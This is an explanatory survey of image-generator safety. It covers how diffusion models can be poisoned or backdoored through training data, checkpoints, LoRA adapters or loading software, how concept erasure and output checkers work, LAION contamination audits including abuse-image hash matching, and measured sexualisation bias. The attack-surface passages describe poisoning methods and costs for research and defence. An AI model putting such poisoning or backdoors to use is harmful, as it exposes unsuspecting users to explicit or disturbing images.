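# Poisoning image generators so that innocent prompts produce explicit or disturbing pictures

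## How image generators are trained, adapted and made safe

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or Flux, is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. People have used these programs to make billions of images. Sometimes a generator produces a sexual, violent or hateful picture from a harmless prompt. Somebody may have deliberately tampered with the data the model learned from, or with the finished model. The model may also have learned to make such pictures without any tampering, because companies train these models on images scraped from the web, which contains plenty of such material. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how generators work, how people build on each other's models, and which safeguards they add.

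### One prompt, from text to picture

Most generators in this research are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, the open model that researchers in this area use most.

When a user types "a photo of a cat", a text encoder splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each embedding also carries traces of other words in the prompt, which matters for erasure. The program then generates a block of random numbers called a latent. A latent is a compressed representation of a picture, much smaller than the full grid of pixels, so it takes less computation to process. A large neural network called the denoiser takes in the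 latent and the embeddings and estimates which part of the latent is noise. The program removes some of that noise and repeats the process, often about 50 times. Finally, a decoder expands the clean latent into pixels.

The words enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies a word's embedding by two learned matrices to produce a "key" and a "value". Each region of the half-finished picture supplies a "query". Where a region's query matches the key for "cat", the layer mixes in the value for "cat". Roughly, the keys determine where in the picture a word acts, and the values determine what it contributes. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the mechanism that gives words their visual meaning. This makes it an obvious target for anyone who wants to clean or corrupt a model.

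The program also uses a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step it runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. This makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

### How a caption binds to a picture

Training uses pairs of images and captions. The program compresses an image into a latent, adds a known amount of random noise, and asks the denoiser to predict that noise. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

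$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is the latent of the training image, $y$ is its caption, and $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the latent. The step number is $t$, with higher steps meaning more noise, and $z_t$ is the noisy latent at that step. $\tau_\theta$ is the text encoder, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The double bars with the small 2s give the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many images, noise samples and steps. $\theta$ is the weights, the adjustable numbers in the networks. Rombach's team trained the text encoder together with the denoiser. Other developers keep a ready-made encoder fixed, as Friedrich, Helff and colleagues did in *No Safe Dose* (2026).

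A training pair might consist of a photo of a cat on a windowsill and the caption "a cat on a windowsill". When heavy noise hides almost everything in the latent, the caption is the best clue to the image, and the denoiser can lower its error only by using the word "cat" to predict ears, fur and a tail. Each such pair adjusts the weights slightly to strengthen this association, and after enough pairs the word alone is enough to produce those features.

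If the same caption is paired with a photo of a car, the same arithmetic shifts the weights towards producing wheels and windows for the word "cat", because that reduces the error. The loss does not measure whether a caption is true. One mislabelled pair among thousands of correctly labelled cat photos will do very little, but mislabelled pairs can have a larger effect if they are concentrated in a batch or use a word that few other captions contain.

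Vision-language models, which describe images in text, now write most of the captions for the millions of training images, as Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. An attacker who can fool the captioning model into describing an image wrongly gets a mislabelled pair without writing a caption.

### Where bad material can enter

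Few people train an image generator from scratch. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) notes that the cost leads developers to update existing models repeatedly, adding a subject in one step and removing an unwanted one in the next. A picture may therefore depend on changes made by several people who don't know each other.

Image generators are first pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web. An attacker can poison this stage without access to the company by controlling some of the images that its crawler will collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) tested a weak attacker who could not change the captions. The researchers found images in a 400-million-pair dataset that were hosted on web domains for sale for $1,000 in total, replaced those images in a local copy of the dataset, and trained a model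 on it. With 1,000 poisoned images, 0.00025% of the data, they changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. The model matches images with text rather than generating them, so the experiment is good evidence that attackers can get access cheaply but much weaker evidence about how poisoning affects generators.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of images. A few poisoned image-caption pairs have more effect here because there is less good data to dilute them. The attacker has to slip the pairs into that set or run the fine-tuning, for example as a hired contractor. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that most published poisoning attacks on text-to-image models target fine-tuning or an earlier stage.

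A checkpoint is a saved, shareable copy of a model's full weights. Whoever publishes one can change any weight directly, with or without poisoned images, but an attacker still needs somebody to download it. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a scenario in which a company takes a model from a public platform to save money, then serves its pictures to customers who don't know where the model came from.

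Many users share something smaller than a checkpoint, a LoRA adapter, which gives a base model a new style or subject. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised the method for language models. It leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns only a change to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a rank of 4, $B$ is 1,000 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 1,000, so the change takes only 8,000 numbers. "Low-rank" refers to the small dimension that $B$ and $A$ share. On the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An attacker can train a small adapter file and get people to load it, much as with a checkpoint but with far fewer resources. A user can also add $BA$ permanently into $W_0$, leaving a single set of weights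 with no separate adapter to inspect.

The remaining target for an attacker is the software that loads the weights, passes the prompt to the text encoder and displays the result. An attacker who can alter this software, for example by maintaining a package that others install, can replace the prompt before it reaches the encoder without changing any weights.

These levels of access matter when comparing experiments. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who could only publish image-caption pairs, attackers who could change only the text encoder, and attackers who could also change the denoiser. Results for the last group don't show what someone who can only publish images and captions online could do.

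### Contamination, poisoning, backdoors and hostile prompts

Contamination means unsafe images in the training data that nobody put there to attack the model. Friedrich and colleagues define its level as the fraction of training images that a safety classifier flags. In their corpus of 7.94 million images, the classifier flagged 96,000, or 1.2%. Audits that use different classifiers can give different levels for the same data.

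In a poisoning attack, somebody deliberately changes the training data so that the model will behave as they want. In the trigger-free form, the attacker corrupts the model's association between an ordinary word and the images it should produce. In experiments by Wu and colleagues on benign prompts, a request for a photo of a cat produced a hateful meme.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. This condition, called the trigger, can be an odd character, a nonsense string, a phrase or an input image. Without it, the model should behave as before. An attacker can plant a backdoor through weights or code as well as data.

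There is no sharp distinction between trigger-free poisoning and backdoors. Braun and colleagues illustrate their backdoor with the trigger "tree", a word anyone might type, so which of the two names to use for such an attack is mostly convention. For ordinary users, what matters is whether a prompt they would plausibly write sets off the attack. A prompt containing a nonsense string wouldn't qualify unless somebody else inserted the string.

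Many researchers study a different problem from poisoning, in which users deliberately write prompts to extract unsafe images from a model that nobody has altered. Wu's team calls this passive exploitation, in contrast to the "proactive" generation of unsafe images from benign prompts. Contamination makes such extraction easier, but a high rate of unsafe images under hostile prompts is not evidence that somebody who asks for a cat is at risk.

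### Safeguards before and during training's aftermath

Developers first filter the training data by removing images that a classifier flags. Filtering after training is expensive because the model must be retrained, and it is only partly effective. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of Stable Diffusion on 4,703 prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, which its makers had retrained on filtered data using 150,000 GPU-hours.

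Concept erasure changes the weights of a finished model so that it no longer draws a chosen thing, such as nudity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes methods that fine-tune the model from methods that compute the new weights directly.

ESD, the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, is the standard example of fine-tuning, and it amounts to classifier-free guidance run backwards. It needs only the name of the concept, $c$, and no new images. A frozen copy of the model, $\epsilon^*$, predicts the noise twice, with $c$ as the prompt and with no prompt. The difference between the predictions is what the concept adds. ESD then trains the working copy, when given $c$, to match

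$$\epsilon^*(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon^*(z_t, t)]$$

which is the no-prompt prediction pushed away from the concept with strength $\eta$. One variant, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, which suits the style of a named artist. The other, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers, and the developers prefer it for nudity, because nudity can turn up when the prompt never mentions it. Strength has a price. At $\eta = 1$ the method removed 83% of nudity cases and cut a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%; at $\eta = 10$ the figures were 92% and 34%. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the same loss for flow-matching models, newer generators that predict a direction of travel from noise to image.

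UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, involves no training at all. It rewrites the key and value matrices in cross-attention. Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices, $E$ the concepts to edit and $P$ the concepts to preserve. UCE looks for the new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

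The first sum maps each unwanted embedding $c_i$ to the output that used to belong to a harmless substitute $c_i^*$, which for nudity is an empty prompt. The second sum keeps the outputs for everything on the preserve list in place. This least-squares problem has an exact, closed-form solution, and the edit takes under a minute. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. UCE is best thought of as redirecting words, because it leaves the rest of the denoiser unchanged, including whatever those layers hold about how the unwanted thing looks.

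*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. Lu, Wang and colleagues observed that a model can still draw a puppy after the embedding of the word "puppy" is replaced, because other parts of the prompt's encoding retain traces of the word. MACE therefore starts with a closed-form edit that removes those traces from the surrounding words. It then trains one LoRA adapter per concept to suppress the concept's attention in the parts of the image where it appears. This training concentrates on the later denoising steps, when a vague face becomes a particular person, so that erasing Bill Clinton does not also damage the model's pictures of Bill Murray. A second closed-form calculation merges the adapters into one set of weights. The method can erase up to 100 concepts together.

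A prompt filter can block or rewrite what a user types, but it is nearly useless against these attacks because a prompt like "a photo of a cat" contains nothing objectionable. The last safeguard is an output safety checker, a separate classifier that inspects the finished image. Stable Diffusion's checker does this by comparing the image with a stored list of unwanted concepts. If the checker classifies the image as unsafe, the program returns a black picture. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch the checker off, which is a large part of why researchers wanted to erase unwanted concepts from the model itself.

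### What the measurements mean

Body-part detectors such as NudeNet are classifiers that look for exposed parts of the body in generated images. Lu's team ran one on the outputs of several models for the same 4,703 prompts that the ESD experiment used:

| Model | Body parts detected | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unaltered | 743 | 14.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on filtered data | 586 | 14.87 |
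| 1.4 after UCE | 182 | 14.07 |
| 1.4 after ESD-u | 123 | 15.10 |
| 1.4 after MACE | 111 | 13.42 |

These are counts of body parts, not explicit pictures, and 381 of the 743 in the first row are armpits, bellies and feet. In the ESD experiment, researchers counted images instead and got 796 for the same model, so totals from different papers can't be compared directly. Detectors also make mistakes. The ESD team found a high rate of false alarms in one category and had to check it by hand. For violence, hate and self-harm, researchers use broader safety classifiers and report the share of images flagged.

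The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a batch of generated images differs statistically from a batch of real ones, and lower is better. Researchers usually compute it on thousands of everyday captions to check that an edit or attack has not damaged the model overall. Small differences in FID mean little. MACE's FID is better than that of the model it started from, and Lu and colleagues say that such fine-tuning shifts the score in no consistent direction. Large jumps are meaningful. UCE's FID stayed near 15 with 100 artists erased but reached 72 with 500. For an attacker, a steady FID is a sign of stealth, because the score covers many prompts and a model can score well while still being corrupt on one of them.

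Attack success rate is the share of attacked prompts that yield the attacker's intended kind of image. Measuring it requires a classifier to identify successes, and different papers use different classifiers. Braun's team, for instance, used a celebrity recogniser when the hidden target was a famous face. In the hateful-meme experiments, Wu's team instead reported the average similarity to the target image, and a similarity of 0.8 does not mean that the attack worked 80% of the time.

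## What audits found in web-scraped training sets

Most public knowledge about contamination comes from two datasets, LAION-400M and LAION-5B. LAION is a non-profit that publishes lists of links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION-400M, from 2021, has about 414 million of these pairs. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion, and Stable Diffusion's developers used parts of it for training.

LAION built both lists from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It collected image links along with their alt text, the short description that a website's author can attach for blind readers. It then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to remove pairs that didn't match. LAION distributes only links, captions and some scores, so anyone training a model must download the pictures from the original websites. Because pictures disappear from the web, two people who do this a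 year apart end up with different data.

Researchers audit LAION's datasets because LAION released them publicly. OpenAI, Google and many other developers keep their training sets private, so problems found in LAION's data are not evidence that it is worse than theirs.

### Pornography behind ordinary words

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M within weeks of its release. They started with LAION's search page, which finds images in the dataset that match a text query. Harmless words connected with women, including words for relatives and nationalities, brought up pornography. But the search page relies on CLIP, so a bias in the search tool could have produced these results. The researchers therefore collected every image-caption pair whose caption contained a given word, then checked whether the caption or the link also contained one of seven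 sexual or suggestive terms.

| Word in caption | Pairs | Pairs with a listed term | Of those, pairs that LAION had labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 |

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was unsafe. Both findings could be true, because the unsafe share of the pairs for one word can differ greatly from the average over all 414 million pairs. A generator learns a word mainly from captions that contain it, so the risk from innocent prompts depends more on the share for each word than on the average.

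The last column is harder to interpret. Birhane and colleagues take it as a sign that LAION's safety labels are unreliable, and they are probably partly right. But their crude word list included "hot" and "adult", which appear in many innocent captions, and if the filter matched parts of words, it counted every "photo" as "hot". The researchers themselves call for much more sophisticated filtering, so the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight.

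They also found that the CLIP filter can score a bad caption higher than a good one. For a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins, CLIP gave 0.28 to a caption about a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, and 0.31 to one about a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. LAION's cut-off was 0.3, so the filter would have kept the photograph with the housewife caption and dropped it with the astronaut caption. The researchers made up both captions, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

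In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger datasets contain a higher proportion of hateful content. They ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The share rated as probably hateful, targeted or aggressive rose from 0.298% to 0.344%. The researchers cautiously describe this as an increase of nearly 12%, comparing the top of the error range for LAION-400M with the bottom of the range for LAION-5B. The central estimates differ by 15%, or 46 more captions in every 100,000.

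Size may not be the cause, because LAION also relaxed the CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation. They also found probably hateful captions in 0.24% of the pairs whose image LAION's classifier rated safe, so filtering by image isn't enough to clean the text.

Some of the worst captions accompanied inoffensive pictures. Such a pair might teach a model to draw something ordinary in response to an abusive prompt. The danger to ordinary users comes from the reverse, an unsafe picture with an innocent caption, which neither audit counted separately. Both audits also relied on searches or samples. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) has since provided labels for the people in the entire dataset, which makes it easier to trace a model's biases to their source.

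### Finding abuse images without looking at them

Audits for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) require a different method. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) explains that searching for or viewing this material is a crime in the United States, even for most researchers.

The usual solution is hash matching. A hash is a short code that a program computes from an image and that can be used to identify it. Organisations with legal authority to view abuse images compute hashes of them and share the list, so others can check for matches without seeing the images. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is one such organisation, and it also receives companies' reports of suspected abuse material. Its analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

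A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, because resizing a picture or changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, summarises what the picture looks like, so a resized copy gets a similar hash. Somebody has to set the threshold for similarity, and a loose one brings in unrelated pictures. Neither kind of hash can find an image that isn't on the list of known images.

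*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute that studies harm from technology. His team first used the PhotoDNA service to fetch and check the links most likely to be a problem. The team sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally look at such images and could reject false alarms. It then looked for entries that resembled the confirmed ones and checked those the same way.

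Because hashes can't identify new images, the team also ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on images that hadn't matched. The Canadian Centre reviewed the highest-scoring images. Separately, the team compared cryptographic hashes from NCMEC with those already in the dataset.

The search produced 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The confirmed instances amount to about one pair in every 5.8 million. The unconfirmed ones may also be real, since the Canadian Centre confirmed matches only "where possible", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

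Thiel calls the result a significant undercount because the hash lists are incomplete, the classifiers miss some material, and the team could not access the images as LAION originally saw them. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel estimated that the true number was at least 30% higher, which the dead links support. Thiel also guessed, from a "gut feeling", that it could be two to five times what the team had found.

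### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, as news of the Stanford findings came out. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had compared the old dataset with about 3,100 hashes from Thiel and 16.2 million from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove abuse images from the web. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported.

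LAION did this without opening any of the links, because it already had hashes of its images. It had computed them in early 2023 to guard against poisoning by attackers who replace the images behind links. LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, so that people could not find the illegal images by comparing the old and new versions.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to abuse material that its partners knew about. It reasons that most of the 1,228 links beyond Stanford's count were probably dead, and it rejects claims that the dataset contained many thousands. LAION seems to contradict Thiel largely because they are counting different things. LAION's figure excludes images that were not on its partners' lists, and because it comes from exact hashes, it also misses altered copies of known images.

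The confirmed count is a lower bound on what early models could have trained on, because Stable Diffusion's developers downloaded their images when more of the links still worked. Dead links justify a lower count only when estimating what somebody can download today.

Abuse images are also a tiny part of the unsafe material. LAION released Re-LAION-5B in two versions. It removed about 65 million pairs from the first, using image scores together with keyword filters. It removed about 176 million, or 3% of the original dataset, from the second to get rid of most of the explicit images. The first version therefore still contains a lot of pornography. Those millions of explicit images are probably a much bigger concern than the 2,236 links for somebody who types an ordinary prompt about adults. LAION restricts both versions to research and strongly advises against building products with them.

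### Discoveries in 2025 and 2026

Stanford had scanned only LAION's data, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that other public datasets could contain similar images. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported on NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images used to train nudity detectors. Image matching and manual review found nearly 680 images that the Centre knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful material involving minors. The Centre did not search for previously unknown abuse images, so this too is an undercount.

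That is about one image in a thousand, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B, which isn't surprising because the nude images came partly from pornography sites. The dataset had been available since 2019, and the Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Much of the research on concept erasure uses detectors of this kind to count body parts. The finding raises serious ethical questions about that research but gives no reason to think the counts are wrong.

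Amazon flagged the most suspected child sexual abuse material, but almost all of it turned out to be false positives. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, revealed in January that Amazon had reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items from its AI training data. In April, Amazon (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that its scans had flagged 1,098,047 items in public web data during 2025, and that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of them, or 0.4%. Amazon had set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything, and it removed all the flagged items before training.

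Amazon now has people confirm matches before it sends a report, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Without that review, Amazon's count would have been about 250 times too high.

A second misunderstanding came from NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single checkbox for "Generative AI" that companies ticked for several different reasons. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that journalists and lawmakers spent months treating Amazon's reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, when none of those reports involved AI-generated images.

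Besides Amazon's reports, NCMEC counted more than 12,000 others in 2025 about abuse material in training data. That count is hard to reconcile with the January investigation, in which an NCMEC official described other companies' reports as "a handful", but the later count is probably more reliable. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported suspected material, while Anthropic said that it had reported none from its training data. These figures don't separate image generators from other kinds of AI, and the companies haven't published how much data they scanned, so nobody can calculate a contamination rate from them.

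### From a dataset to a model

An audit of a dataset can't establish which images a particular model trained on. Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B's development, told 404 Media that its models used a filtered subset. Thiel told Hendrix that the earliest Stable Diffusion models had trained on a broad cross-section, including images that LAION's classifier had marked as unsafe. Even when a developer certainly used an image, its effect could be large or too small to notice. In the report, Thiel considers it likely that the abuse images have some influence on a model's output but does not claim that the influence is drastic, and is particularly concerned about repeated copies of the same image. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different shares of unsafe images.

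Cleaning a list of links also does not change a model already trained on it. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safety measures, and estimated that there were probably thousands of such models. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models they had built from them.

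## Measurements of sexual objectification learned from web images

An image generator can sexualise people whom the prompt describes neutrally, even if nobody has attacked it. If many web photos captioned "woman" are sexualised and few captioned "man" are, a model that has learned its data well will reproduce the difference. Classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect, may widen the difference.

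In psychology, sexual objectification means treating a person as a body, or as a collection of body parts, valued mainly for its use by others. Experiments have found that people attribute fewer emotions, thoughts and intentions to someone they see this way. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adapted several of these experiments to AI models. It mainly tested nine versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. OpenAI had trained eight of them on its own collection of 400 million image-caption pairs, and the ninth, OpenCLIP, was trained on LAION-400M. These models are now old, so the results are best read as a historical baseline.

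### The embedding association test

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Training increases the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and decreases its similarity to the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

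The embedding association test uses these similarities to compare two sets of images, $X$ and $Y$, with two sets of texts, $A$ and $B$. Each image $w$ gets a score:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The score is positive if the image fits the texts in $A$ better than those in $B$. The effect size is then

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

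The numerator is the difference between the average scores of the two image sets, and the denominator is the standard deviation of all the scores together.

Suppose $X$ is two photos of fully clothed women and $Y$ is two photos of partly clothed women, all looking angry. $A$ contains texts like "angry person" and $B$ contains texts like "person". With invented similarities, the scores might be:

| Photo | Mean similarity to $A$ | Mean similarity to $B$ | Score $s$ |
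|---|---|---|---|
| Fully clothed, 1 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Fully clothed, 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Partly clothed, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Partly clothed, 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | −0.03 |

The average score is 0.025 for the first pair and −0.015 for the second, a difference of 0.04. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.025, so $d = 0.04 / 0.025 = 1.6$.

By the usual convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so 1.6 is very large, although the similarities differ by only a few hundredths. The effect size, $d$, measures how consistently the two sets of images differ, and it can't exceed 2 when the sets are of equal size. It doesn't measure how often a generator will produce a sexualised picture.

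### Clothing and emotion

Wolfe's team tested CLIP on a standard set of photographs of ten white women. Each woman posed with several emotional expressions, once fully clothed and once partly clothed. The team compared the photos with two sets of text, identical except that one included an emotion word such as "angry". If CLIP had learned the human bias, the texts with the emotion word should fit the photos of fully clothed women relatively better.

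For strongly expressed anger, the effect was significant in seven of the nine models and reached 1.37. For strongly expressed sadness, it was significant in five and reached 1.61. Happiness gave no consistent result, and one model had a large effect in the opposite direction. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that happy faces are so common online that CLIP treats happiness as the default.

The team also made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect its similarity to a text. When the text named an emotion, the average maps for clothed women highlighted only the face, while those for partly clothed women also highlighted the chest. In a second experiment, a captioning program built on CLIP wrote 1,000 candidate captions for each photo. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she was partly clothed as when she was clothed.

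CLIP seems to recognize emotion less reliably when a woman is wearing less. It is unclear whether this is specific to women, because no equivalent set of photographs of men existed. Bare skin might have the same effect in photographs of anyone.

### Photographs of professionals

The third experiment did compare women with men. The researchers collected 20 photos each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google Images, leaving out anything suggestive. They then ran the association test with one set of texts describing somebody to kiss or have sex with and another naming the profession. The test measured only how well these texts fitted the photos, and CLIP did not write any captions.

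Compared with the photos of men, the photos of women matched the sexual descriptions more closely than the professional ones. The effect was significant in eight of the nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The largest effect was 1.20.

Because the score subtracts one similarity from the other, a woman's photo can score high just because its similarity to "chief executive" is low. A stereotype about who runs companies could therefore produce much of the effect without any sexual association. Separating these two explanations would require examining the similarities to each set of texts individually.

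### From the encoder to the picture

The last experiment tested two generators that use CLIP in different ways. VQGAN-CLIP repeatedly adjusts a picture to increase its CLIP similarity to the prompt, so any bias in CLIP's scores directly affects the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses only CLIP's text encoder, with its weights frozen. Its denoiser learned what to draw for each text embedding from a subset of LAION-5B, so it could also have picked up the bias from that data.

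Wolfe and colleagues gave VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion neutral prompts about teenage girls and boys, generated 100 images per prompt, and ran a pornography classifier on the output. They did not look at any image from a prompt about a minor. The highest share of images flagged as sexualised for any single prompt about girls was 73% with VQGAN-CLIP and 42% with Stable Diffusion. For boys, it never exceeded 9%.

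The researchers trace the bias to CLIP, which is plausible for VQGAN-CLIP but less so for Stable Diffusion, given their own results. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the ViT-L/14 encoder, which was one of only two CLIP models with no significant effect for either anger or sadness, and the one in which the happiness effect was reversed. In the test with professionals, however, the same encoder had an effect of 1.11 for medicine and 0.68 for business. The denoiser's training images are at least as likely a source of Stable Diffusion's bias. Swapping the encoder alone would help settle this, but the team didn't try it.

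The team also did not vary the training data. The closest comparison is between OpenCLIP and the OpenAI model with the same architecture. OpenCLIP had larger effects in all six emotion tests but a smaller effect for business. Because this is only one pair of models, which may differ in more than their data, the comparison does not establish that the pornography auditors found in LAION-400M caused the larger effects. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) gives broader support to the idea that an encoder's bias depends on its training data.

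### Could the classifier be the biased part?

The flagged rates would be misleading if the classifier wrongly labeled pictures of women as sexual more often than pictures of men. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three such classifiers on paintings and other artworks, and two of them wrongly flagged works depicting women significantly more often than works depicting men.

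Wolfe's team checked its classifier on 200 VQGAN-CLIP images from prompts about 18-year-olds, which two of the researchers also labelled by hand:

| Rater | Women, judged sexualised | Men, judged sexualised |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 75% | 9% |
| Second researcher | 88% | 12% |
| Classifier | 47% | 3% |

The classifier missed sexualised images of both sexes, and the gap in percentage points was wider in the human labels than in the classifier's. The classifier is therefore very unlikely to have created the disparity, at least in this generator's pictures of adults. However, the raters may share some of the same bias, and they knew the study's purpose.

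Independent human ratings point the same way. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, proposed a definition that fits the problem of innocent prompts well. A generator amplifies harm when

$$H(i) > H(t) + \tau$$

where $H(i)$ is how harmful the image is, $H(t)$ is how harmful the prompt is, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer picks. The researchers, who work at Google, took 1,125 prompts and images from a public contest to find failures in DALL-E 2 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Five or six trained raters judged each prompt and each image separately.

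Pictures of women were significantly more likely than pictures of men to be more sexual than their prompts, but there was no significant difference for violence. Contestants were looking for failures, so the data can't be used to estimate how often this happens in normal use.

In one of the paper's examples, Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated a picture that included blood from a prompt about a person venting frustration, and an analysis of the cross-attention layers linked the blood mainly to the word "frustration". In another, a prompt that only described a man as black and gay produced a sexualised picture, which shows that neutral descriptions can sexualise men as well as women. Changing the word for his race made little difference, but changing the word for his sexual orientation reduced the effect considerably.

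### Generators since 2025

Later studies use different prompts and measures, so it is impossible to say how much the disparity has changed since 2022, but it persists in open models.

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compares 13,200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with as many from 3.5 Medium. The prompts asked for a front photo of a man or woman of a stated race, usually with an adjective such as "happy" or "trustworthy". Both models showed more bare skin on women than on men, whatever the adjective, and a classifier flagged the women more often. The pattern persisted in the newer model, although Stability AI had curated its data more heavily, including with pornography classifiers. Doh and colleagues used the same open-source classifier as Wolfe's team and acknowledge that it may be biased, so the two studies' flagging rates aren't fully independent.

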